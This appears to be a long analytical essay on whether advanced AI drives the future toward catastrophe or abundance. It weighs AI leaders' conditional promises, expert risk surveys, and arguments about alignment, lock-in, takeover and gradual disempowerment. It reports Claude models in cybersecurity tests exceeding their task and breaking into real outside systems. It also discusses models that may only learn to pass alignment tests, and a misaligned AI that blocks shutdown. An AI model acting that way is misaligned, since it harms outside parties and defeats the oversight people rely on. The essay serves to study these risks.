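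A forecast may also assume a particular policy. Researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland asked AI experts about 24 risks under two scenarios. In the "business as usual" scenario, organisations and governments continue their existing practices but add no safeguards specific to AI. MIT Sloan reported that the experts gave 18 of the risks more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome in that scenario, but only five if people adopt reasonable, cost-effective safeguards. A catastrophe here could fall far short of doom, with just over a million deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2030, according to MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*. Quoting only the first result would make it sound as if the experts expected nobody to add such safeguards.

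Finally, some figures include disempowerment (the permanent loss of human control), while others cover only extinction. A commenter on *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"* considered this kind of ambiguity the biggest problem with the term "p(doom)". They prefer to think about risks under stated conditions, such as whether AI systems scheme against their developers and whether a responsible company has a three-year lead.

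### The conditions in three promises

Amodei's fullest account of the good outcome is his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. At the start, he denies being a "doomer" and explains that he focuses on risks partly because they are "the only thing standing between us" and a "fundamentally positive future". Taken literally, this is close to the two-outcome view. If only the risks stand in the way, averting them leads to the good future, which leaves little room for a middle outcome.

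In the next paragraph he sets a much stricter condition, offering to sketch a world with powerful AI "if everything goes right". People could avert catastrophe without everything going right, as his later sections show. He sees "no strong reason" to think AI will favour democracy and peace in the way he expects it to favour health. He calls the triumph of liberal democracy "not guaranteed, perhaps not even likely", and he is less confident that AI can address inequality than that it can invent new technologies. So on his account AI could cure most diseases and also strengthen dictators, an outcome between catastrophe and abundance. The opening remark might still be true if "risks" includes dictatorship and inequality, but then it is nearly a tautology, because "risks" would cover anything that could make the future bad.

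The essay covers five areas: physical health, mental health, poverty, governance, and work and meaning. If each had an 80% chance of going well given success in the ones before it, the chance of all five going well would be only 33%. Amodei later gave a 75% chance of things going "really, really well". For all five areas to have that chance, each would need about 94%, again given success in the ones before it. It is unclear whether his 75% referred to success in all five areas or to something less.

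Amodei also treats benefits and risks differently. He thinks AI and many of its benefits are probably "inevitable (unless the risks derail everything)" because market forces drive them, while the risks "are not predetermined" and people's actions can greatly change them. He comes close to stating the conditional reconciliation himself, since he expects the benefits unless disaster prevents them and thinks the size of the danger depends on what people do.

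His individual predictions often omit the condition. The central one, that AI-enabled biology "will allow us to compress" 50 to 100 years of progress into five to ten, contains no "if". Amodei returns to the condition at the end of the essay, where he calls his vision "plausible if everything goes right with AI" and admits he doesn't know whether it is realistic. He also notes that with an unaligned AI "we're back to talking about risks". Quoting the biology sentence alone therefore makes a conditional forecast look unconditional. By January 2026, when he published *The Adolescence of Technology*, his optimism was itself conditional. Axios reported that he expected humanity to get through the transition only if AI leaders and governments were candid with people and took the threats more seriously.

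In *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman (2025) put his unconditional predictions first and his main condition near the end. He wrote that the gains to quality of life "will be enormous" and that in the 2030s intelligence and energy "are going to become wildly abundant". He made one early prediction conditional, writing that with "good governance", abundant intelligence and energy would let people have almost anything else. After many more promises, he added that "we do need to solve the safety issues" and listed alignment as the first step of a suggested path forward, but he didn't explain what happens to the abundance if that step fails.

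Ars Technica's *What the heck is wrong with our AI overlords?* (2026) summed up Altman's essay as "AI is all upside". That is unfair to Altman, who also predicted that "some things will go really wrong", but the mistake is easy to make when so many of the promises come without conditions. Mowshowitz, in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, objected that Altman was trying to convince people that everything would be fine when "the default" was the opposite. The two men may be assuming different conditions. Altman could be right about what happens if people solve alignment, and Mowshowitz about what happens if they make no special effort.

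Musk's recent promises are mostly unconditional. After a White House summit on AI in late September 2026, he said the "most likely outcome is an age of abundance" (Kanchwala, 2026, *'Most Likely Outcome Is An Age Of Abundance'*). He was ranking abundance above every other outcome, so his forecast already includes the chance of disaster. In July he had made an exception for a catastrophe such as global nuclear war. He also promised a "universal high income", although Puri noted that the transition and the fair distribution of the benefits remained uncertain (2026, *Elon Musk Says AI Could Make Everyone Rich and Provide Better Healthcare*).

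The conditional reconciliation doesn't work for this statement by Musk, but he doesn't need it, because the 90% and 10% he gave the same month add up to 100%. According to the Chinese portal Sina, he made a weaker claim at Tesla's shareholder meeting on 3 December, saying that AI and robots were more likely to bring universal high income than doom. Someone could agree with that while giving universal high income a 30% chance, doom 10% and everything else 60%.

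| Speaker | Promise | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei | A world "much better than the world today" | Stated: "if everything goes right with AI" |
| Amodei | Many benefits seem "inevitable" | Stated: "unless the risks derail everything" |
| Amodei | 50 to 100 years of biology in five to ten | Dropped, though the opening and closing supply it |
| Amodei | 20% annual growth in poorer countries | Stated: a "dream scenario" that needs joint effort |
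| Altman | Intelligence and energy become "wildly abundant" | Dropped |
| Altman | "we can theoretically have anything else" | Stated: abundant intelligence and energy, and "good governance" |
| Altman | The world gets "so much richer so quickly" | Dropped |
| Altman | "maximum upside and minimal downside" | Stated: if we can harness people's "collective will and wisdom" |
| Musk | Abundance is the "most likely outcome" | None: the forecast is unconditional |

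### Warnings that change the outcome

A forecast of catastrophe can make the catastrophe less likely, whereas a weather forecast has no effect on the weather. If people respond to the warning, the risk may fall below the forecast figure. Unfolding Atlas' *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* compares such forecasts to shooting at a target that moves with each shot.

Suppose a forecaster thinks catastrophe is 40% likely without strong action and 10% likely with it. Suppose also that the chance of strong action is twice the p(doom) she publishes, because higher figures prompt more people to act. If she publishes 40%, strong action becomes 80% likely and the true risk falls to 16%. If she publishes 10%, strong action is only 20% likely and the true risk is 34%. The only accurate forecast is 25%, which makes strong action 50% likely and the true risk 25%.

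In some cases no single published figure can be accurate. Suppose the risk is 40% if people do nothing and 10% if they act, and they act only if the published figure is at least 20%. Publishing a figure of 20% or more then lowers the risk to 10%, while publishing a lower one leaves it at 40%. A conditional warning, such as "40% without strong action, 10% with it", stays accurate however people respond. The Unfolding Atlas essay recommends making more predictions of this kind.

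Conditional warnings also remove a temptation to exaggerate. A leader who wants governments to act could do more good by publishing 40% than the 25% he believes. A leader who wants to reassure customers has the opposite incentive, and if he succeeds, he makes disaster more likely. An unconditional p(doom) from someone who hopes to influence policy may therefore not be what that person believes.

Forecasters often overlook how people will respond to a threat. In *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk*, Schubert argues that people too often predict that others will "sleepwalk into a disaster". He cites Marx, who thought the ruling classes would fail to avert a bloody revolution, and predictions about Y2K, the date bug that people feared would crash computers in 2000. Pichai's optimism also depends on people responding to danger, since he expects humanity to rally as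 the risk rises.

A good outcome doesn't refute a warning that people heeded. Suppose an observer thinks the forecaster is as likely to be right as a sceptic who sees no risk. The forecaster puts the chance of avoiding catastrophe at 90% with strong action and 60% with none, while the sceptic puts it at 100% either way. If strong action follows and no catastrophe happens, the observer's confidence in the forecaster should fall only from 50% to about 47%. If nobody acts and there is still no catastrophe, it should fall further, to 37.5%.

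But a good result doesn't prove that the warning was right either. After Y2K caused little damage, some people credited the preparations. Unintended Consequences' *The Self-Defeating Prophecy (and How it Works)* describes this as plausible for countries that spent heavily on fixing the bug, but raises the question of countries that didn't. Countries that did little are the natural comparison because they show what happened without the precautions. There would be no such comparison if a superintelligence escaped human control everywhere at once.

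When the possible disaster is extinction, the record is also biased. In *The Anti-Preparedness Paradox*, Kind imagines a civilisation that does nothing about asteroids. Its people judge this policy a success unless an asteroid hits, in which case nobody is left to judge it a failure. Survivors can therefore mistake luck for evidence that the risk was small. If Kind is right, even the observer's drop to 37.5% may be too large.

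### Expert forecasts under slow and rapid progress

*Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) describes a LEAP survey from May and June 2026 that shows how much a stated condition can affect a forecast. Experts estimated, under different scenarios, the chance of a catastrophe directly caused by AI in which more than 10% of the world's people die within five years. In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant to human workers by 2030. In the rapid scenario, it matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks.

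| Catastrophe by | Slow progress (median expert) | Rapid progress (median expert) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 12.5 |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% | 5 |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% | 5 |

An expert near these medians could therefore warn of a 10% risk this century or a 2% risk without changing their mind. The median expert also attributes about 30% of all catastrophic risk to AI if progress is slow, and 67% if it is rapid.

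The scenarios describe progress only up to 2030, so the 2% includes worlds where AI speeds up later, and doesn't measure the risk from AI that stays weak. The gap can't all be attributed to speed, because a world with rapid progress might also have fiercer competition or looser regulation. The Forecasting Research Institute claims only that its questions "partially identify" the added risk. In their written explanations, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress leaves less time for policy and society to adapt. Some expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules before a larger one killed a tenth of humanity, so they had already allowed for the kind of response that Schubert thinks forecasters overlook.

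Turning these answers into an unconditional forecast requires the probability of rapid progress. An earlier LEAP survey asked instead what percentage of the panel would choose the rapid scenario in 2030. As titotal pointed out in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, the report originally misstated the result as the average expert seeing a 23% chance that the world in 2030 would best match that scenario.

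To show why it matters whether a question is about AI progress or about the panel, titotal imagines an expert who gives rapid progress a 23% chance. She expects the panel to recognise rapid progress 90% of the time, but also to see it wrongly 20% of the time when progress is slow. By the law of total probability, her chance that the panel will choose "rapid" is

0.90 × 0.23 + 0.20 × 0.77 ≈ 0.36

or 36%, well above her 23% chance that progress really is rapid. The question in the survey was different again, because it asked for a share of people and not a probability at all. The Institute corrected its wording, but titotal thinks many respondents probably misread the question, so nobody can be sure what the 23% measures.

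Without a reliable probability for rapid progress, we can only roughly estimate the median expert's overall risk for 2100, which is probably between 2% and 10%. Even the correct probability would give only an approximation, because the law of total probability applies to one person's probabilities and not necessarily to the medians of a group.

Rapid progress also makes some middle outcomes more likely. With no assumption about AI, the median expert expects about two of the ten largest economies to be authoritarian in 2040, the same number as now. Assuming rapid progress, the median expert puts the chance of four or more at roughly 25%.

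The same assumption raises the expected benefits. In a follow-up survey, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert expected 1.65 million deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 if progress is slow, but 500,000 if it is rapid. The median expert also expected American life expectancy in 2100 to be 85 years with slow progress and 95 with rapid progress. A leader who assumes rapid AI progress can therefore both warn of greater danger and promise better health. But the experts' good outcome is much more modest than Musk's. Even with rapid progress, the median expert expected advanced economies to grow by 5% a year in 2050, and forecasters expected people around the world to be hardly more satisfied with their lives in 2040 than they are now.

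## Why advanced AI might lead to very good or very bad outcomes

Experts expect rapid AI progress to bring both greater dangers and greater benefits, but higher stakes alone don't make middle outcomes unlikely. Premise 4 is that something about advanced AI also drives the future toward one extreme or the other. Writers on AI risk have proposed four ways this could happen. Alignment may be all-or-nothing. AI that speeds up AI research may magnify small early differences. A system or group that gains decisive power may be impossible to dislodge. And a safe superintelligence may protect humanity from other dangers.

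### Origins of the claim

In *The Future of Humanity*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted long-run futures into four types: extinction, repeated collapse and recovery, a plateau not far above today's technology, and a "posthuman" condition, in which technology or economic growth has radically changed human life. He argued that the middle two were unlikely to last, which leaves extinction and posthumanity, though his definition of posthumanity doesn't require life to be good.

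In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom describes technological maturity as the point at which a civilisation has close to the greatest control over nature that it could ever achieve. In his scheme, reaching maturity doesn't guarantee a good outcome, because humanity could reach it in a badly and permanently flawed form. Bostrom counts that as an existential catastrophe, a term that covers both human extinction and any permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential.

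Tim Urban brought the idea to a mass audience in January 2015 on his blog, Wait But Why. He pictured each species wobbling along a balance beam, from which 99.9% of species so far have fallen into extinction. He credited Bostrom with calling extinction an "attractor state", which species are always close to falling into and never come back from. A superintelligence used well could instead carry humanity into a second attractor state, "species immortality", which would be just as permanent. Urban thought superintelligence would probably knock humanity off the beam in one direction or the other. But his two states differ in whether the species survives, and an immortal species could still live badly.

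The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky gave the best-known reason to expect a sharp split. In his 2022 essay *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*, he argued that people must get alignment right on the "first critical try". Engineers usually learn from failures, but a misaligned AI that can kill everyone would leave nobody to try again.

In October 2016, at the opening of a research centre in Cambridge, the physicist Stephen Hawking said that powerful AI would be "either the best, or the worst thing" ever to happen to humanity. He said we did not yet know which, and he did not explain how either outcome would come about. He also warned of autonomous weapons and of new ways for a few people to oppress the many. Humanity could survive both, so some of the dangers he listed fall short of the worst outcome.

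| Mechanism | Starting point | Process | Result | Where it could break down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass-or-fail alignment | People build an AI they cannot stop | The AI pursues its goals with overwhelming ability | Near-utopia if the goals are right, catastrophe if they are wrong | People catch and correct errors, or partly right goals are good enough |
| Capability feedback | One developer is slightly ahead, or an AI's goals are slightly off | AI speeds up AI research, and differences grow | Small early differences decide the outcome | Returns diminish, or corrections outpace errors |
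| Irreversibility | A system or group gains decisive power | It blocks rivals and changes of course | The outcome becomes permanent | Power stays divided, or a mediocre outcome becomes permanent |
| Protection | People build a safe superintelligence | It prevents or defends against other disasters | Humanity's survival is secure | Its owners fight one another, or people are safe but unfree |

### Alignment as pass or fail

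Yudkowsky defended the pass-or-fail view in a comment on *Five Worlds of AI*, a 2023 blog post by the computer scientists Aaronson and Barak. He imagined an AI with thousands of separate desires, 90% of which are easy to satisfy and 10% of which require using up all the nearby galaxies. The world that best satisfied the AI might have no place for happy people, and Yudkowsky thinks that goals which arise by accident in training would almost never make room for them. On this view, one uncontrolled desire would be as dangerous as a thousand, so getting most of an AI's goals right would not make the outcome any better.

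Boaz Barak replied that even a very intelligent AI could not see far into the future, so it would have reason to preserve things it might need later. Harvard University, which hopes to last for centuries, manages its endowment cautiously for the same reason. People have also come to value preserving other species as they have learned more. Barak's reply is a stronger argument against expecting extinction than against expecting loss of control. Humanity might survive as endangered animals do in a reserve, which many people would still call doom.

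Amodei also rejects the pass-or-fail view, although his 25% and 75% seem to leave no room for a middle outcome. In *Anthropic's Chief on A.I.: ‘We Don’t Know if the Models Are Conscious’*, an interview with the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat, he placed himself between people who think AI will simply follow instructions and people who think it will inevitably seek power. He said training an AI is more like growing an organism than writing a program, but developers can find and "address problems one by one". He called alignment a "complex engineering problem" and expected something to go wrong with someone's AI system.

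Yudkowsky could accept all of this for today's models. He and Amodei disagree about how much developers can learn from weak systems before they build one they cannot stop. Nate Soares, who wrote a book on AI extinction with Yudkowsky, explained on the podcast Clearer Thinking why good behaviour might not last. Our ancestors' taste for sugar and fat led them to eat healthily because the available foods were healthy. Once people could invent fast food, the same taste led them to eat unhealthily. An AI's training could likewise leave a small flaw that matters only when the AI gains new options. The comparison also gives some support to the other side, since a mismatch between training and later life can do only partial damage: people who can buy fast food live much longer on average than their distant ancestors did.

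### Evidence from 2026

Current models look partly aligned. In its August 2026 *Risk Report*, Anthropic separated the misalignment it knows about from two kinds it might have missed. Context-dependent misalignment appears only in some situations, while pervasive misalignment affects a model's behaviour generally. Anthropic considered severe pervasive misalignment very unlikely and thought its safeguards would probably prevent catastrophic harm from the other kinds.

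In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed these arguments in October for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, but mainly because its models' abilities were limited. They gave less credit to safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They worked only from the company's internal report, and Anthropic could veto their review, though it removed nothing.

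If today's models pose little risk because their abilities are limited, they haven't yet faced the test Yudkowsky has in mind. The behavior of a model that couldn't take over if it tried provides little evidence about how a more capable model would behave if it could.

Several incidents show what partial alignment looks like in practice. In one, the UK AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, and Anthropic's usual cybersecurity safeguards were off. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test and took actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

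Claude models also broke into real outside systems in four other cybersecurity tests. They had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company then searched about 481 million transcripts of its models at work. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that an automated first stage flagged, and the search found no other cases as severe. Four cases in 481 million is about one in 120 million, compared with nine in 43, or about one in five, in the institute's test. Neither figure is a failure rate for ordinary use, because the model had no chance to do such harm in most of the transcripts and an unusually good chance in the institute's test. But the gap suggests that a model's alignment depends heavily on its situation.

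Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents partly to poor security and partly to two flaws in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Neither flaw is a general hostility to people.

Partial alignment doesn't guarantee a middle outcome, though. In *Does most AI x-risk come from mostly-aligned models?*, RohanS (2026) was about 90% confident that current AI systems try to do roughly what developers and users intend in the vast majority of cases. If so, he thought it 80% likely that this would remain true of early superintelligences, which makes a 72% chance of both. Yet he believed that even if people only ever built such systems, misalignment would carry an existential risk above 10%, because of what the systems would do in the remaining cases. Owen Cotton-Barratt disagreed. He thought that most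 of the risk came from AI systems that consistently pursue large unintended goals, although rare lapses could make people more likely to end up with such systems.

Even rare failures could matter if an AI performs enough tasks. If each task has an independent one-in-a-billion chance of starting a catastrophe that nobody can stop, the chance of at least one catastrophe over a billion tasks is about 63%. If the AI is a hundred times more reliable, the chance falls to about 1%. Gradual improvements in alignment therefore gradually reduce the probability of catastrophe, even if the only possible outcomes are a full catastrophe or none. Partial alignment leads to a middle outcome only if the damage from each failure stays limited, as it has so far.

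Researchers also lack reliable ways to tell how aligned a model is. Cotra wrote in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that there were no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to seize control. Training may only have taught models to do well on alignment tests. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes the company's fixed tests, its monitoring during training and use, and its audits that try to provoke bad behaviour. OpenAI acknowledges that each method has limits.

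Uncertainty about how hard alignment is could produce a forecast with two peaks even if success comes in degrees. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger (evhub, 2025) considered most current language models "pretty well aligned" but was very worried about future ones. He used a graph by his colleague Chris Olah on which the difficulty of AI safety runs from trivial, through feats like the steam engine and the Apollo programme, to impossible. Someone very unsure where the difficulty lies on that scale will think it unlikely to fall exactly where present efforts would half succeed. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) similarly thinks Anthropic's approach could be enough if the problems are hard but within the company's reach, but that things look "rather grim for everyone" if they are much harder.

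### Feedback that magnifies small differences

The mathematician I. J. Good described the basic feedback loop in 1965. A machine better than people at all intellectual work could design still better machines, which would lead to an "intelligence explosion". *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues) explains how this could turn a small lead into an enormous one. Once AI does most AI research, the supply of human experts no longer limits progress. AI might also ease shortages of computing power by helping people design and make better chips. Any gap between the leader and its rivals could then only grow.

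Whether the gap really grows depends on how strongly capability speeds up further progress. Let C be a developer's capability, and let it grow according to

dC/dt = kCᵖ

where k is a constant and p is the strength of the feedback. Developer A starts 10% ahead of developer B, and both follow the same rule. The table compares them when B has become ten times as capable as it was at the start.

| Feedback strength, p | B's capability | A's capability | A's lead |
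|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (diminishing returns) | 10 | 10.3 | 3% |
| 1 (exponential growth) | 10 | 11 | 10% |
| 2 (accelerating returns) | 10 | 110 | 1,000% |

With exponential growth, the absolute gap widens, but B stays the same number of months behind A. The lead becomes insurmountable only if p is above 1, or if a fixed lead of a few months is enough to win. With diminishing returns, B nearly catches up. The growth in the last row cannot continue for long, because the formula soon gives infinite capability.

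METR has found evidence that AI is already speeding up its own development. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because AI was helping with the research. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) adds that Anthropic's July models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research, though the risk of catastrophe from them was still low.

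These findings don't reveal p, because a company can speed up without pulling away from its rivals if AI helps them just as much. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because that evidence could help other developers move faster. This suggests Anthropic's rivals could still catch up.

A large lead in capability also won't make the future very good or very bad unless feedback magnifies differences in the quality of the outcome. Let x measure how far events are from a tipping point, with positive numbers on the good side, and let the S-shaped logistic curve described earlier convert x to value. If the forecast of x is a normal curve centred on the tipping point, with a standard deviation of 0.5, the forecast of value has one peak. If feedback then multiplies every distance from the tipping point by four, the standard deviation becomes 2, and the forecast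 of value has two peaks near the extremes. Most of the probability still lies well between those peaks, though, and moving most of it toward the ends takes a larger multiplier, such as ten.

The multiplier can also be less than one. If people correct errors faster than the errors grow, the possible futures move closer together and the forecast keeps its single peak. Feedback in AI research therefore produces two extremes only if it is faster than this correction.

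Amodei told Douthat that there are "diminishing returns to intelligence" in fields such as biology, where researchers still have to run experiments and get medicines through regulators. He thinks a hundred million AI systems as capable as the best human experts might do almost as well there as a "machine god". Such delays would limit how quickly AI could bring abundance, though software that improves other software faces fewer of them.

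In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish progress in AI methods from the slower work of turning those methods into useful products and getting people to adopt them. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electricity, because owners first had to redesign them around it. If AI spreads in a similar way, institutions have time to adapt and people remain in charge. The result would be a middle outcome, with AI about as important as electricity.

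The finding that AI research has sped up doesn't refute this argument, because Narayanan and Kapoor's main point is about adoption. Amodei also expects adoption to lag behind the technology, but only slightly. However, slow adoption weakens the promise of abundance more than the warning of catastrophe. Hospitals and regulators have to accept an AI-designed treatment before it can help anyone. A misaligned AI could do harm with only access to a computer network, and the model in the UK institute's test affected real organisations that had not adopted it. Slow adoption could therefore replace the good peak with a middle outcome and leave the bad peak where it was.

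### Power that nobody can take back

An early success or failure with advanced AI might settle the long-run outcome because it could be impossible to reverse. Supporters of this argument expect the first developer of superintelligence to gain a "decisive strategic advantage", enough power to defeat everyone else with little loss to itself. Amadori and colleagues write that the leader might use cyberattacks to disable an enemy's ability to retaliate, or build defences that stop nuclear missiles. It could then shut down every rival AI programme, by threat or by force, and remain dominant from then on. A misaligned superintelligence with the same advantage could keep people from ever switching it off or changing its goals.

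Lock-in is the point at which values, institutions or the division of power become effectively permanent. But lock-in preserves whatever is in place when it happens. If a moderately corrupt government gains decisive power, its corruption could become permanent, along with decent health care and a rising standard of living. Anyone who argues that lock-in leads to either very good or very bad outcomes therefore also has to show that only very good or very bad orders can become locked in.

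Advocates of a decisive advantage can partly answer this by arguing that absolute power tends to corrupt whoever holds it. Amadori and colleagues point out that a democracy could win the race and then lose its freedom in a "snap coup". For example, an engineer could take control of the AI system through a hidden back door. The group in charge would no longer have to fear voters, courts or soldiers who refuse orders. This makes a bad locked-in order more likely than a mediocre one, but many dictatorships have been neither catastrophic for humanity nor close to utopia.

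Power may also stay divided among several countries that have advanced AI and deter one another, as nuclear powers do now. Amodei told Douthat that a treaty to stop everyone from making the next, more powerful model was "not going to happen", because the commercial and military value was too great. But he thought that even Russia and North Korea might agree to block AI from helping anyone build biological weapons. A world with such limited cooperation could be tense and unequal for a long time.

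In their 2025 paper *Gradual Disempowerment*, Jan Kulveit and colleagues describe a route to permanent loss of control that requires neither a decisive advantage nor a single alignment failure. They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people. Companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over these roles, institutions have less reason to respond to what people want. Each replacement may make sense by itself, since a company or an army that keeps people in charge could lose to one that doesn't. Eventually people could have too little influence to reverse the process.

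This argument undermines the pass-or-fail picture without making the bad outcome less likely. Every AI system could do what its owner asks, and so pass as aligned in the ordinary sense, while humanity still loses control. That loss would come without a clear break, but Kulveit and colleagues think it could end in an existential catastrophe, so a gradual process can still lead to an extreme result. They also describe a long period in which people have some influence but less each year. Anyone forecasting the world in 2050 would have to count that as a middle state, even if it later ends badly.

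### Safety from everything else

The good peak depends on what a safe superintelligence could do about other threats. It might develop vaccines within days, spot an approaching asteroid and help governments avoid accidental wars. The chance of extinction would then fall and stay low, which is how Wait But Why gets from safe AI to species immortality. A separate literature discusses this idea of a dangerous period followed by safety.

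Even if a superintelligence does what its owners want, they may still want to fight. Two rival states could each have a perfectly aligned system and use it to design better weapons. Alignment removes the danger that AI acts against its owners' wishes, but ending the danger of war between the states would still require some form of political agreement or the victory of one side.

Protecting people could also take away their freedom. If a single person with an AI assistant could make a deadly virus, governments might have to watch everyone to reliably prevent it. Amodei told Douthat that AI could transcribe conversations recorded in public places and work out who belongs to the political opposition, which no government could do by hand. People in such a society might be safe from pandemics and war for thousands of years and still have no say in how they live. That future would rank near the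 top for survival but much lower for overall value.

### Five worlds and a compromise

The most concrete list of middle outcomes comes from Aaronson and Barak. They describe five worlds and deliberately choose extreme cases of each.

- In AI-Fizzle, progress runs out of steam and AI has about as much effect as nuclear power has had.
- In Futurama, AI is as important as the Industrial Revolution, remains a tool and does far more good than harm.
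- AI-Dystopia has the same technology as Futurama, but with mass surveillance, lost jobs and a tiny rich elite.
- In Singularia, AI systems improve themselves until they resemble an alien civilisation, and they treat people as benevolent gods would.
- In Paperclipalypse, equally powerful AI systems wipe out humanity, either from hostility or because they don't care whether people live.

Only Singularia and Paperclipalypse correspond to the two peaks. Aaronson and Barak gave no probabilities, and they allowed for mixtures and moves between worlds. Since they wrote, AI-Fizzle has become much harder to defend, because progress has sped up and AI is doing some of the AI research. Futurama and AI-Dystopia require AI to remain under human direction, but they don't require it to stall.

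Aaronson and Barak also noticed that some people might call a future Futurama while others called it AI-Dystopia. Similarly, billions of people have escaped poverty under the present economic system, but critics still point to its inequality and suffering. One commenter suggested that people who worry about AI talk past each other because some are trying to get Futurama instead of AI-Dystopia, while others are trying to get Singularia instead of Paperclipalypse. A person who takes only Singularia and Paperclipalypse seriously starts with a forecast that has two peaks.

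In *Why I do not have a strongly bimodal prediction*, Lovre expects something closer to Futurama, with gradual change, uneven abilities and trade between people and AI systems. Lovre therefore recommends giving the welfare of AI systems much higher priority, partly to show future systems that humanity wants to cooperate.

The claim about uneven abilities is plausible for the near term, but it does little to rule out catastrophe. An AI that is superhuman at breaking into computers and ordinary at everything else could still do enormous harm. The unevenness would not last if AI research eventually improved the weaker abilities.

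Trade is a better reason to expect a lasting middle outcome. Two parties can both gain from trade even when one is better at producing everything, because each can specialise in what it does relatively well. But trade requires that neither side can take what it wants. People trade with weaker neighbours when laws, habits or the likely losses from a fight restrain them. A superintelligence with decisive power would face no such losses, so Lovre's argument works best in a world where many AI systems and institutions hold one another in check.

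### Whether middle outcomes are only temporary

Supporters of the two-outcome view can accept all these middle states and still argue that none will last. Bostrom gives the most careful version of this argument. He says that an endless cycle of collapse and recovery would need a cause that, for many thousands of years, was strong enough to bring down every advanced civilisation but never strong enough to kill everyone. A permanent halt near today's technology would be a strange break with history, since the world has changed more in the past six generations than in the previous 5,000 years.

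Bostrom also considers a plateau somewhat above the present level. Technical difficulty could cause one only if it blocked every route to a posthuman condition, including biotechnology, nanotechnology and AI. If people instead chose to stop, every country and underground group would have to abide by that decision forever. Enforcing it, through worldwide surveillance or mind control for example, might change human life so much that the result would itself be posthuman.

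Bostrom's argument makes it unlikely that technology will stay at a middle level permanently, but it doesn't show that value will end up at an extreme, as the two-outcome defence requires. A surveillance state that bans further research for 10,000 years could count as posthuman because it radically changes how people live, yet still be a middle outcome in value, stable but unfree. The same could be true of a society in which people live for a thousand years but a few families own nearly everything.

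The time scale also matters. Suppose a world between catastrophe and near-utopia has a 1% chance of the first and a 2% chance of the second in each decade, and that both are permanent. It will eventually reach one or the other, with a one-third chance of catastrophe and a two-thirds chance of near-utopia. But the chance that it is still in between is 74% after a century and about 5% after a thousand years. The leaders' promises are mostly about the next five or ten years, and over that period the middle outcome would be by far the most likely.

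If the middle world also had a 1% chance per decade of locking itself in, the final odds would be 25% for catastrophe, 50% for near-utopia and 25% for a permanent middle outcome. Irreversibility helps keep the two peaks apart, but it can equally sustain a third peak between them. The middle could also last without lock-in if the chance of leaving it fell over time. If that chance were 26% in the first century and halved every century after that, the world would have about a 56% chance of staying in the middle forever.

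The reply that middle states are temporary therefore depends on the case against a stable, mediocre order. Some philosophers make that case with an argument about value rather than AI. They argue that even a rich and free society could miss out on nearly all of the value it could have had.

### Amodei's "subtle bad endings"

Amodei made his remark about "subtle bad endings" in an interview, after Douthat read him the end of Richard Brautigan's poem "All Watched Over by Machines of Loving Grace", which gave Amodei's essay its title. To Douthat it sounded like a dystopia in which machines are in charge, however kindly they behave. Amodei answered that the positive and negative worlds might be hard to tell apart at first, and perhaps "even in their fairly late stages". He then wondered whether the good ending was relatively close to some of the subtle bad ones.

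Someone then brought up the fruit in the garden and summed up the idea as "very small thing, big divergence". *Anthropic's Chief on A.I.: ‘We Don’t Know if the Models Are Conscious’* doesn't label the speakers, so these words may be Douthat's, with Amodei agreeing. Either way, the context suggests the phrase means that small differences lead to outcomes far apart in value, which fits the two-outcome view and the idea that feedback magnifies small differences.

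If the two paths stay similar until late, however, early good news is weak evidence of which outcome will follow. Cured diseases, fast growth and mostly obedient AI systems would appear on both paths. Even Amodei's engineering approach would be less likely to work, because developers can fix problems one by one only if they can see them.

The poem also shows how similar the endings might look. Amodei hoped for AI models that watch over people and want the best for them but leave them their "freedom" and "will". In Douthat's dystopia, the machines are just as benevolent and people just as comfortable, but the machines are in charge. Both futures would score similarly high on any measure of health, income or survival. They would form separate clusters only on a measure that gives great weight to who is in control, and people living in one might not be able to tell which it was.

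## Whether the value of the future falls into two clusters

Some writers on the long-term future claim that its total value is almost certain to be either close to nothing or very high. If they are right, every lasting outcome that seems to fall in the middle is actually near one extreme once all its consequences are counted. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, states this claim most precisely and then argues against it.

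### Dichotomy and Maxipok

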